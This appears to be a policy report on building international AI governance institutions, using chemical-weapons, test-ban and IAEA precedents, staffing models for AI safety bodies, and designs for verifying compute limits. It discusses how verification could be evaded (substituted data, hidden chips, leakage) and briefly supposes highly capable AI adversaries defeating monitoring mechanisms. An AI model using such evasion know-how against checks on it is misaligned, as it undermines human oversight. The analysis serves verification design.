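The chemical weapons commission had more than four years to prepare. It came into being on the day the treaty opened for signature and first met in The Hague less than a month later. By April 1997, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), it had draft financial regulations, a draft agreement with the Dutch government, a working laboratory, a headquarters under construction, stores of inspection equipment and a class of trainee inspectors. The member states' first conference approved more than 70 decisions in May, and Leklem notes in *CWC Parties Hold First Conference, OPCW Declared Fully Operational* that the commission had already taken most of them.

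The commission also had to decide how much to spend on a treaty that might not take effect for years. The treaty would enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than January 1995. The OPCW's spokesman later told the radio programme Common Ground that many people had expected it to take effect on that date. The commission therefore split its work into two phases. In the first, a smaller staff would draft rules and develop procedures for as long as necessary. The 65th ratification would then release a second budget for what the organisation needed immediately after entry into force.

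That ratification came on 31 October 1996. The first phase had cost roughly 25 million guilders in all of 1996, while the second was budgeted at 30.4 million for about six months. If the commission had started the second phase in time for January 1995 and kept spending at that rate, the delay of a little over 27 months would have cost up to 140 million guilders more. The true figure would have been lower, because some of the second budget went on one-time purchases. But governments might have stopped funding the commission after paying for two years of idle inspectors.

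An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. Its drafters would need to fix an interval between the last necessary ratification and entry into force, and set aside money to be released automatically upon that ratification. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it would double one and a half times during a six-month interval, so an interval that long makes sense only if the institution needs the time.

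Because the chemical weapons commission had 162 member states and decided by consensus, it left a list of unresolved issues to the new organisation. Cuba and Iran, for example, were still raising questions about inspection equipment in May 1997. Two weeks before the convention entered into force, 97 members still owed a total of 11.3 million guilders, or 37% of the second-phase budget.

The commission had planned for three countries to declare chemical weapons. By December, eight had declared weapons or a past ability to produce them, and Russia had yet to join. The electronic system for handling declarations was also late, so staff had to process confidential documents on paper.

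The member states were less prepared than the institution. Each had 30 days to declare its relevant weapons and chemical facilities, and only 31 of 87 did so in time, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Organisation on the Implementation of the Convention* (1998). By the end of 1997, 70% of members had sent a declaration, though many were incomplete. The Arms Control Association found that most members, including the United States, were still in "technical non-compliance" after a year.

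The inspectors nevertheless completed 125 inspections in 22 countries in 1997. By June 1999 they had done more than 500 in 29 countries, including 120 at commercial plants, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Inspections of American commercial plants did not begin until 2000, because Congress did not pass the law needed to implement the treaty until October 1998 and officials then had to write the regulations. An AI inspectorate could face the same delay at privately owned data centres, because a preparatory commission cannot pass the national laws that would let inspectors in.

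The test-ban commission has now lasted thirty years. Its secretariat opened in Vienna in March 1997, six months after the treaty opened for signature. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the commission's monitoring network detected it and member states had a first analysis within hours, even though the treaty was not in force. But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion, because governments agreed to those inspections only once the treaty is in force. An institution can therefore begin work before its treaty enters into force on tasks that need no further consent, such as analysing data that members choose to share.

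### How quickly governments built the first AI bodies

No treaty has yet created an inspectorate for AI. The nearest equivalents are the British and American institutes that test models, the EU's AI Office, the scientific panel that the UN set up to inform its members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that it set up to bring them together. All of these took less time to found than the OPCW, but they began without comparable powers.

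| Body | Founding decision | Produced in the first year | Produced in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | test results for five models; Inspect, free software for testing models | tests of new models with the US institute; a £15 million fund for alignment research |
| US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | November 2023 | draft guidance on misuse; access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and China's DeepSeek |
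| EU AI Office | January 2024, in effect from February | early drafts of the code of practice; guidelines on banned uses | the finished code; guidelines for developers of general-purpose models |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | September 2024 | terms of reference | appointment of the panel's 40 members; the first full Dialogue scheduled for July 2026 |

The British AI Safety Institute had a head start because it grew out of an existing taskforce. The government announced the taskforce on AI models in April 2023, with £100 million of initial funding, and turned it into the institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Ministers needed no act of Parliament because the institute is part of a government department. It published its first test results in May 2024, thirteen months after the government announced the taskforce. Setting it up this way was fast, but it left the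 institute with no legal power to demand a model from a company, so it has depended on developers' cooperation ever since.

The delays are easier to trace at the American institute, where getting access to models took longest. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023 and named its director in February 2024. Congress provided up to $10 million in March. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models before and after release, and on 19 November it published its first evaluation, of a Claude model, jointly with the British institute. The institute had a director and a budget within about four months of the announcement, but it took ten months to secure access and then less than three more to publish a result. An earlier access agreement would probably have sped up that result more than an earlier budget, although the staff also used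 the wait to develop their tests.

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision, inside an existing directorate, before the AI Act passed. This let officials organise work on the code of practice as soon as the Act was in force. But the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, a year after their duties began. That was 30 months after the decision to create the Office, or seven and a half doublings at four months each.

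Progress was slowest at the UN, even though its new bodies have no power over companies or governments. World leaders agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly took eleven months to settle their terms of reference. It appointed the panel's members, over American opposition, in February 2026, seventeen months after the Compact. The first *International AI Safety Report*, with the British institute as its secretariat, took about fourteen months. Its experts answered to a smaller group of governments and did not have to wait for the General Assembly to elect them. The UN's slower process may gain its panel wider acceptance, especially among countries that had little say in the earlier report.

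### What a change of name or mandate interrupts

In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit and added a team on criminal misuse. The institute continued its main work on dangerous capabilities, with no obvious break in its output.

The American institute was less fortunate. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had given it many of its tasks, and its director left the following month. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. It published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, but its next published model evaluation, of DeepSeek, came at the end of September 2025. Some testing continued privately during those nine months, so the gap in publications overstates the interruption. But the removal of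 Collin Burns in April 2026 and the reported pause in publication that June suggest that the disruption was not limited to the change of president.

The new name probably mattered less than whether the government still wanted the work. British ministers renamed a programme they supported and changed some of its priorities, while the new American administration had inherited its programme from an opponent. This dependence on political support also limits the value of founding an institute quickly, because a minister can create one with an announcement and a successor can redirect it just as easily.

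A treaty protects an institution's mandate better than it protects the person in charge. In April 2002, under American pressure, the OPCW's members dismissed José Bustani, who had led the organisation since its first conference. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The inspections continued because the treaty still required them.

### Are central institutions too slow and too rigid?

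Cihon and colleagues give two reasons to be wary of putting AI under one central international institution. The first is that creating one takes time. Talks over new technologies tend to be hard when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when governments know much less than companies do, and both are true of AI. While governments negotiate, the leading developers and states can establish their own practices, which become the starting point for any later rules.

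Their second reason is that a central institution may be hard to change. It gives lobbyists a single target, and its procedures can outlast the problem they were designed for. They cite the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules and who takes part. A public failure could discredit better proposals, and if the institution survived without achieving much, governments might use it as an excuse not to build anything else. A collection of separate bodies would fail completely only if all of them failed at once.

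The founding dates support the first reason. The OPCW took 57 months to get from treaty text to inspections, which would span about fourteen doublings at the four-month rate. But separate bodies can also be slow to correct mistakes, as an example from Cihon and colleagues shows. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments were meanwhile trying to reduce greenhouse gases through climate agreements, and they did not resolve the conflict until they amended the protocol in 2016.

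The evidence on rigidity is mixed. Eisenhower wanted the IAEA mainly to draw down the superpowers' stocks of nuclear material and distribute them for peaceful use. When that failed, officials found other work, including technical assistance for developing countries, which the Statute does not explicitly mention.

The agency also used a clause that Thailand had proposed at the 1956 conference, allowing any state to request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting the non-nuclear countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though some delegates had thought it naive because they believed no sensible government would ask for inspections. The Board adopted new sets of safeguards rules in 1965 and 1971 without amending the Statute.

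Membership and power were harder to change. The formula India devised in 1956 for allocating Board seats still applied forty years later, and almost every country it had assured of a continuous seat still had one. The dispute over who should represent China lasted until 1971, and the People's Republic did not join until 1984. An AI institution that began without China might not be able to wait that long.

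Defenders of permanent institutions can reply that an institution has to be founded only once. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, notes that governments often turn to existing bodies and legal texts after an unexpected change, because this can be quicker than developing something new. Governments negotiated the notification convention quickly after Chernobyl, partly because the IAEA already had guidelines and a meeting place. The OPCW responded even faster in Syria. After a sarin attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, and an OPCW team arrived to begin the work on 1 October, 41 days after the attack. Governments could not have founded and trained a new inspectorate in that time.

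Both cases also had the backing of the leading powers, and the tasks suited existing institutions. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at undeclared sites, so the IAEA needed wider access rights. Its Board did not approve a model agreement for them until May 1997, and each country then had to accept it separately. Stix argues that building a new institution can sometimes be quicker and cheaper than restructuring an old one.

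Cihon and colleagues accept that rigidity depends more on design than on centralisation, and suggest periodic renegotiation, modular expansion and expiry dates as remedies. The IAEA's history supports another remedy, letting the institution write its own technical rules under a broad founding text. But even the IAEA's Board took four years to replace its first safeguards rules and another six to add the next set. At four months per doubling, those intervals would span twelve and eighteen doublings, so an AI institution would also need a way to adopt new rules without waiting for consensus among its members each time.

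## Hiring and training the people

An institution with a budget and a legal mandate can still need years to assemble its staff. It has to advertise posts, choose among applicants, check their backgrounds and train them, while some earlier hires leave. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is right that human learning is hard to speed up, but several of these delays come from rules that governments could change.

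### From a vacancy to a working inspector

US federal agencies took about 100 days on average to fill a post in the early 2020s, against a target of 80. Staff who handle classified information then need a security clearance. In late 2024, the fastest 90% of top-secret clearances took about eight months on average. Some recruits can do unclassified work while they wait, but the tests of cyber abilities under the executive order of June 2026 are classified. At the four-month rate, METR's time horizon doubles twice while an engineer who has left an AI company waits eight months for a clearance.

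Agencies can make offers quickly when they have to. According to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA planned to hire 329 people for "mission-critical" posts and expected to make about 180 tentative offers by the end of June. A tentative offer usually still depends on a background check, so the number who have started work may be lower. CISA had also recently lost many of its staff.

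The IAEA gives new nuclear inspectors an introductory course of about three months, and they learn much of the rest on the job. The OPCW carried out its first chemical weapons inspection seven months after the ratification that released money for its final preparations. Training could be that short because the organisation recruited people who already knew chemistry or munitions. Similarly, AI inspectors with industry experience would mainly need to learn the law and how to handle evidence. Training people who had never trained a model would take much longer.

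Governments can also refuse individual inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state has 30 days to say whether it accepts an inspector the agency proposes. An AI inspectorate would probably face more refusals, because a former employee of an American AI company, for example, would be unwelcome in a Chinese data centre.

### Planned and actual staff

The EU's AI Office needed about two years to reach the size planned for its first day. The original plan was to have more than 140 staff when work began in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In early 2025 the Office had about 85, of whom only about 30 worked on applying the AI Act, according to European Business Review. It had 100 in May 2025, when Euronews (2025) reported a new plan to reach 140 by the end of the year. It had passed 140 by June 2026, according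 to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The unit that oversees the most capable models is much smaller. It had 36 people in August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over those models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes an expansion of the Office by 38 people at the same time. Those 38 may have been mostly the unit's existing staff, because 38 additions would have roughly doubled the unit, and a New York Times article from late September still put it at about 40 (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

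People who want stronger enforcement think the unit should be about four times as large. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030.

The EU AI Office has trouble hiring for several reasons. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025, reports advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. Applications take months, and some candidates accept other jobs before they hear back. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Many European specialists have also moved to the United States or prefer to live in cities with more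 AI companies than Brussels.

Senior posts were the slowest to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission then chose Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn.

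The British institute hired much faster. Within three months of its founding, its recruits had more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier AI companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The British government had exempted it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It could pay more than the civil service normally does and, for many technical roles, hire people of nearly any nationality. Its initial funding was more than twice the AI Office's budget. At least two members of the AI Office moved to the institute in 2025.

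According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If the British number had not changed since August 2025, the American centre had at most about 80 staff. The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 it still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

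More money would probably help this centre more than faster procedures would. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a job notice issued under the centre's old name, used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip much of the normal competition when qualified candidates are scarce. But by the end of September 2026, NIST (2026) listed both the Frontier Assessment and Partnerships teams as not hiring. A bill in Congress would double the centre's annual budget to $20 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

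The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls on AI chips. During the October 2025 government shutdown, the administration dismissed some of the bureau's employees, including staff who dealt with Silicon Valley, according to HotNews.ro's *Concedierile lui Trump amenință să compromită planul de acțiune al Casei Albe*. A judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. Even if the bureau kept all these employees, the episode gave them a reason to look for safer jobs.

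### A simple staffing model

Suppose an institution hires h people a month and loses a share a of its staff each month. Its staff S then changes at the rate dS/dt = h − aS. If it starts with nobody, after t months it has

S(t) = (h/a)(1 − e^(−at)).

With illustrative inputs of 10 hires a month and 2% monthly departures, it reaches 200 staff after

t = −ln(1 − 0.02 × 200/10)/0.02 ≈ 25.5 months.

An institution that adds ten people a month would take 20 months to reach a staff of 200 if nobody left. With departures, and if recruits need eight months for clearance and three for training, and ten a month complete both, it takes 36.5 months to have 200 working staff. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it doubles about nine times in that period.

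Hiring 15 people a month instead of 10 would cut the 25.5 months to 15.5, while halving the departure rate would cut them only to 22.3. Departures matter more later, because staff can never exceed h/a, the size at which as many people leave each month as arrive. That limit is 500 in this example. An institution that hired four people a month with the same departure rate would never quite reach 200.

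The 2% is close to the monthly departure rate at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. CyberScoop reports that the laboratory had 289 employees after losing about 89 over the previous year. If it hired nobody in that time, it began with about 378, and the rate was ln(378/289)/12, or about 2.2% a month. This is probably high for an ordinary year, because the administration was encouraging federal employees to leave.

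The table applies the model to three real cases. The AI Office as a whole already had 85 staff at the start of the period, so its formula is S(t) = h/a + (85 − h/a)e^(−at).

| Body | Period | Staff | Hires a month if nobody left | Hires a month at 2.2% departures | Ceiling at 2.2% departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 to August 2025 | 0 to 250 | 8.9 | 12 | about 540 |
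| EU AI Office, all staff | February 2025 to August 2026 | 85 to 145 | 3.3 | 5.9 | about 270 |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | June 2024 to July 2026 | 0 to 36 | 1.4 | 1.9 | about 85 |

The illustrative rate of 10 hires a month is therefore about what the fastest of these bodies achieved. The safety unit's rate is far too low to reach the 160 people that the think tanks want by 2030. Even if nobody left, the unit would not reach 160 until late 2033. If 2.2% of staff left each month, it would never reach 160, because it would stop growing at about 85. To reach 160 by the end of 2030, it would have to hire almost five people a month, about two and a half times its past rate.

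The model assumes a constant hiring rate, although governments usually create posts in batches. For example, MLex reports in *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the office plans to hire another 53 people. New posts can raise the hiring rate suddenly, but only if enough qualified people apply. The model also counts everyone equally, so it understates the damage when the only person who knows how to run a particular test leaves.

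More staff would not solve every enforcement problem. The AI Act generally exempts tests that a company runs before releasing a model, so it was unclear how the law applied to the attack on Hugging Face. But an understaffed office has to rely more on what companies report about themselves. In November 2026, Uuk described an open letter asking EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about computing power and test results.

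### Negotiators and political turnover

People who understand both frontier AI and diplomacy are scarcer than engineers or diplomats. Suppose a government offers to show inspectors a data centre's electricity records but not its software. The other delegation has to judge, perhaps overnight, whether a company could carry out a forbidden training run without those records revealing it, and whether the refusal to show the software is final. Diplomats usually change posts every few years, which leaves little time to learn the engineering, and high pay gives engineers a reason to stay in industry.

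A delegation can pair the two kinds of specialist. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, before diplomats began negotiating a test ban. But pairing works only if the engineers remain available throughout the talks. If 2.2% left each month, only about 35% of the original team would remain after the four years that Guest expected an agreement on AI training to take.

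The same few specialists are also in demand inside government. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. This could bring technical knowledge closer to decision-makers. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier that year, CAISSI had tested at least one of them, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. But the move would take three experienced people from a small centre, and critics worry that political appointees would influence the centre's findings.

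Britain has tried to connect the two groups by having Jade Leung serve as both the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. This saves time because she already knows the test results, but if she leaves or loses the prime minister's trust, the institute's independent advice will be harder to replace.

The American centre has changed directors quickly. Chris Fall became director after the White House removed Collin Burns, then resigned after three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NIST's director has run the centre since then, in addition to his main job. Each new head needs time to learn the work and may change the priorities, and the last two directors' short tenures may discourage candidates for the job.

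New institutions are especially vulnerable to a change of government because most of their staff are recent recruits, who usually have weaker protection against dismissal. In February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute was fifteen months old, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST employees still on probation expected to lose their jobs, and described the institute as "gutted". That word was probably too strong, because the organisation was still testing frontier models in 2026 and still had Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety.

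### How companies move people

AI companies can give staff new tasks without recruiting. In 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 engineers to different work, slightly more people than the whole AI Office employed that August and about four times as many as the Office's safety unit. The engineers already had contracts and access to the company's systems, so Anthropic did not have to advertise posts or wait for clearances.

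The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic had spent years recruiting those engineers. Governments can also reassign people quickly, as Britain did with its AI taskforce, but they have few AI engineers in other departments to move. When they reassign a general official instead, as the Commission did with Delescluse, they get somebody who knows the procedures but has to learn the subject. A company can also move people to work on complying with a new rule, or on ways around it, before the regulator has filled its first vacancy.

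### Secondments, special pay and outside evaluators

Governments can borrow specialists for a year or two. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has proposed "tours of duty" for people who would test models and then return to the private sector. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) suggests a reserve of technical experts who could help the government without interrupting their careers. A reserve would save the most time if its members got their clearances and training in advance, so they could start work soon after an incident.

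An employee whom a company lends to the agency that tests its models has an obvious conflict of interest, since they may hold the company's shares or hope for promotion when they return. NIST requires its testers to make financial disclosures, which can reveal shares but not hopes of promotion. A stricter rule would bar people from testing the models of any company that had recently employed them. If three companies each supplied three members of a nine-person team, six could still test each company's models, whereas excluding everyone with industry experience would leave no one. The removal of Burns over his time at Anthropic may make other people from AI companies less likely to apply.

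Higher pay attracts permanent staff without this direct tie to an employer. The British example suggests that governments can recruit good people without matching industry salaries, though Britain's freer procedures and wider choice of nationalities also helped. Matching those salaries for a hundred specialists, at a million dollars each, would cost $100 million a year, which is Obernolte's entire proposed budget for the American centre. Special pay reduces the temptation to leave but does not remove it. An inspector who hopes to work for a company later may be lenient with it, or may try to impress it by finding problems that others missed. A waiting period before inspectors can join companies they have inspected would help, but it would make the inspector's job less attractive.

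Outside evaluators can start sooner because other employers have already hired and trained them. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel outnumbers the safety unit's staff, but its members only advise part-time, so they cannot replace full-time investigators. In the United States, CAISI also planned to work with guest researchers and nonprofit organisations, according to ExecutiveGov.

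An evaluator's independence depends on who pays and who controls access. Under the White House Accord, companies hire their own auditors and can replace them the next year. An evaluator who takes no fee may still need a company's permission to test its unreleased models. A government could remove both problems by paying the evaluators itself and requiring companies to give them access. It would still need some experts of its own to judge the evaluators' work and to take over if they withdrew.

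## Preparing the means of verification

Even a fully staffed inspectorate needs a way to check whether a government is keeping its word. Limits on training frontier AI are hard to verify because a forbidden training run uses the same buildings, chips and electricity as permitted work. Most proposals start with the chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones running for months, and few companies can make or afford them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what inspectors could check today or soon, including the amount of computing power, its rough location and how much of it goes to training rather than inference (running a finished model).

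Two rivals would each want to know where the other's chips are, what they are running, and whether the other has undeclared sites. Undeclared sites are the hardest problem because inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre, but visits to declared sites cannot prove that there are no others.

### From declarations to joint tests

The work begins with declarations, in which each government lists its data centres, the chips in them and the companies that run them. A list proves nothing by itself, but a government that leaves something off it commits a violation. Governments can compile their lists before there is a treaty, and the many late declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention suggest they should.

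Outsiders can partly check such a list with satellite imagery. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looks at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and finds that company announcements did not always match the activity visible on the ground. Satellite images can be taken without anyone's consent, but they do not show how many chips are under a roof or what they are computing.

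A chip count starts with the records of factories and sellers and follows each chip to its present location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips because secret data centres appear difficult to detect. But the records have gaps. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median estimate, smuggled chips provided about a tenth of the training capacity China acquired that year. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from known cases, but each year of poor tracking adds to the chips inspectors would later have to find.

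Inspection procedures specify how many visits each side may make, how much notice it must give, and what inspectors may open or copy. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, a US–Soviet nuclear treaty, according to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A government could rehearse inspections by planting a violation in a domestic data centre and seeing whether its own inspectors find it.

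Inspectors cannot see what a data centre computes between visits, so many designs add monitoring hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps, devices that record traffic, on every data-carrying wire between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later ask the operator to produce the original data for some of these fingerprints. If the operator substitutes harmless data, the fingerprints will not match.

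The auditor can then have the same model run again on the same input and compare the outputs. A small random sample is enough. If the auditor re-runs a fraction f of all outputs, the chance that n false ones all escape is

(1 − f)^n.

If f is 0.1%, 1,000 false outputs have a 37% chance of all going undetected, but for 5,000 the chance is less than 1%. This works only if the operator makes its software exactly repeatable, which may slow it down.

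A simpler check is to limit bandwidth, the rate at which groups of chips can exchange data. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips that answer users (inference) mostly send text. Suppose each rack of chips can send only 10 megabytes a second. One full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a million megabytes and would take about 28 hours to send, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference. Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the check, and there is little public evidence on how well those methods work for the largest models.

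Engineers then have to fit the hardware into data centres that are already running. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of tapping a data centre's outside connections would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Traffic between chips inside the building is far heavier, and taps for it would probably have to be installed in phases. Access is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost, because a company would have to let a rival government's equipment into its most valuable building.

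Finally, both sides need to try to defeat the equipment before they rely on it. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, describes its 2026 pilots, which include a rack-scale test system and a testbed for a government-funded team of attackers. This is a vendor's account of its own work. Amodo adds that it needs companies and governments to say which claims they most want to verify. The field is still tiny, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met to draw up its roadmaps.

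| Step | Possible without a treaty | Needs the other side's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | registering domestic chips and data centres | exchanging and questioning the lists |
| Chip counts | tracking sales, studying satellite images | access to the other side's factory records |
| Inspection procedures | rehearsals at home | visits abroad |
| Monitoring hardware | design and prototypes | a design both sides accept |
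| Installation | trials in volunteers' data centres | installation in the rival's data centres |
| Joint testing | attacks by a government's own experts | attacks by both sides on the final equipment |

Most of the engineering can therefore take place during negotiations. Suppose the talks last Guest's four years, the technology takes two years to develop, and installation takes one year after signing. The system would be working five years after talks open if engineers start immediately, but seven years if they wait for a signature. At one doubling every four months, METR's time horizon would double six times in those two extra years.

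### The sequence in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed public attempt to put these steps in order is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters, released in July 2026. The scenario recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's text, describes the two governments reaching an agreement in the late 2020s. They then take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing chips, and move almost all of them into licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips also go to these data centres.

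AI development stops at first. Companies then resume building larger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the governments pause development when AI systems are roughly as capable as the most talented humans, and use those systems to study how to make superintelligence safe. Development beyond that level restarts in 2040, although Astral Codex Ten says the date was chosen partly for the story and the wait could be much longer.

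The project's follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, dates the first resumption to January 2030. This assumes that the participants quickly become confident that nobody can steal the models' weights; otherwise, the pause could continue until they are. Astral Codex Ten estimates that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years. A two-year programme would have to begin by January 2028 to be ready for that resumption, and earlier to allow time for installation. The blogger has recommended grants to groups building this technology, so he knows the field but may be optimistic about it.

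The plan's other central number is the share of chips the two governments could find. Astral Codex Ten gives 98.5%, on the grounds that most chips are in data centres too large to hide and sales records can lead investigators to the rest. It then says that at least 98.5% of China's own chips would be under audit, but this does not follow from the project's estimate, as quoted by a reader of the follow-up post. The quoted estimate, with 80% confidence, is that a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI computing power. If China had 14% of the world total (an invented figure), hiding 1.4% would mean hiding a tenth of its own chips.

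That estimate also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The median was equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects the project.

The danger from the hidden chips depends on how much a shortage of computing power slows research. The follow-up post estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, would take six times as long with a tenth of the computing power (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times). If every tenfold cut slowed progress sixfold, a year's progress would take about 26 years with 1.5% of the original computing power. This fits Astral Codex Ten's report that the project expects a secret programme to need more than a decade.

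But the result depends heavily on the comparison. A single company leading the race would never have had all the world's chips. If it had a tenth of them, a secret programme with 1.5% of the world total would have 15% as many chips as that company and would be only about four times slower. The result also depends on how capable the secret programme's AI systems are at the start.

Ordinary computers are a less likely place to hide AI training. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret. Better algorithms and chips will gradually weaken this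 protection, which is one reason the plan does not rely on an agreement lasting indefinitely.

According to the follow-up post, Tom Davidson objects that the plan lets the stock of monitored chips keep growing. If the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly use all of them for the research they had restrained. The post suggests a variant that would limit the number of chips instead. This would also be easier to enforce, because counting chips is easier than judging algorithms.

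### How other lead times compare

Other assessments range from a few months to five years, partly because they describe different equipment. The notes to MIRI's draft agreement cite a 2024 estimate that ideal mechanisms built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and that less secure but potentially workable ones would be available in months. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, verification of data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

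| Technology | Estimated development time | Doublings at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| Less secure mechanisms on chips | months | up to about 3 |
| Monitoring for Plan A's licensed data centres | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 6 |
| Ideal mechanisms on chips | 2 to 5 years | 6 to 15 |

Plan A's shorter estimate is plausible for equipment added to existing data centres, because adding equipment avoids redesigning chips and waiting for the new ones to replace the old. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design. It doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, which would be hard to manufacture. Small, simple devices compute and compare the fingerprints, while separate, more powerful machines re-run the sampled work in a room with no outside connection.

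Isolating the room protects large secrets better than small ones. If the machines could leak only a thousand bits a second, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to leak. A description of a new training method might fit in a few pages and leak within minutes.

These estimates count from when somebody pays for serious work, so an estimate of two years made in 2024 does not mean that the technology will exist in 2026. They also exclude the time needed to move chips, install equipment and persuade a rival that the equipment works. One to two years is therefore better read as the time to a device that is ready to install than to a working inspection system.

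The work may also get harder with time. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that can resist highly capable AI adversaries. A device that survives attacks by human experts in 2027 could face much stronger attackers by the time the agreement takes effect.

### Crude checks early or strong checks later

Governments could begin with satellite images, sales records and bandwidth limits, and add stronger checks as they become ready. Several weak checks can be useful together. If three independent checks each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real checks are less independent than this. For example, an undeclared site would escape every device installed at declared sites.

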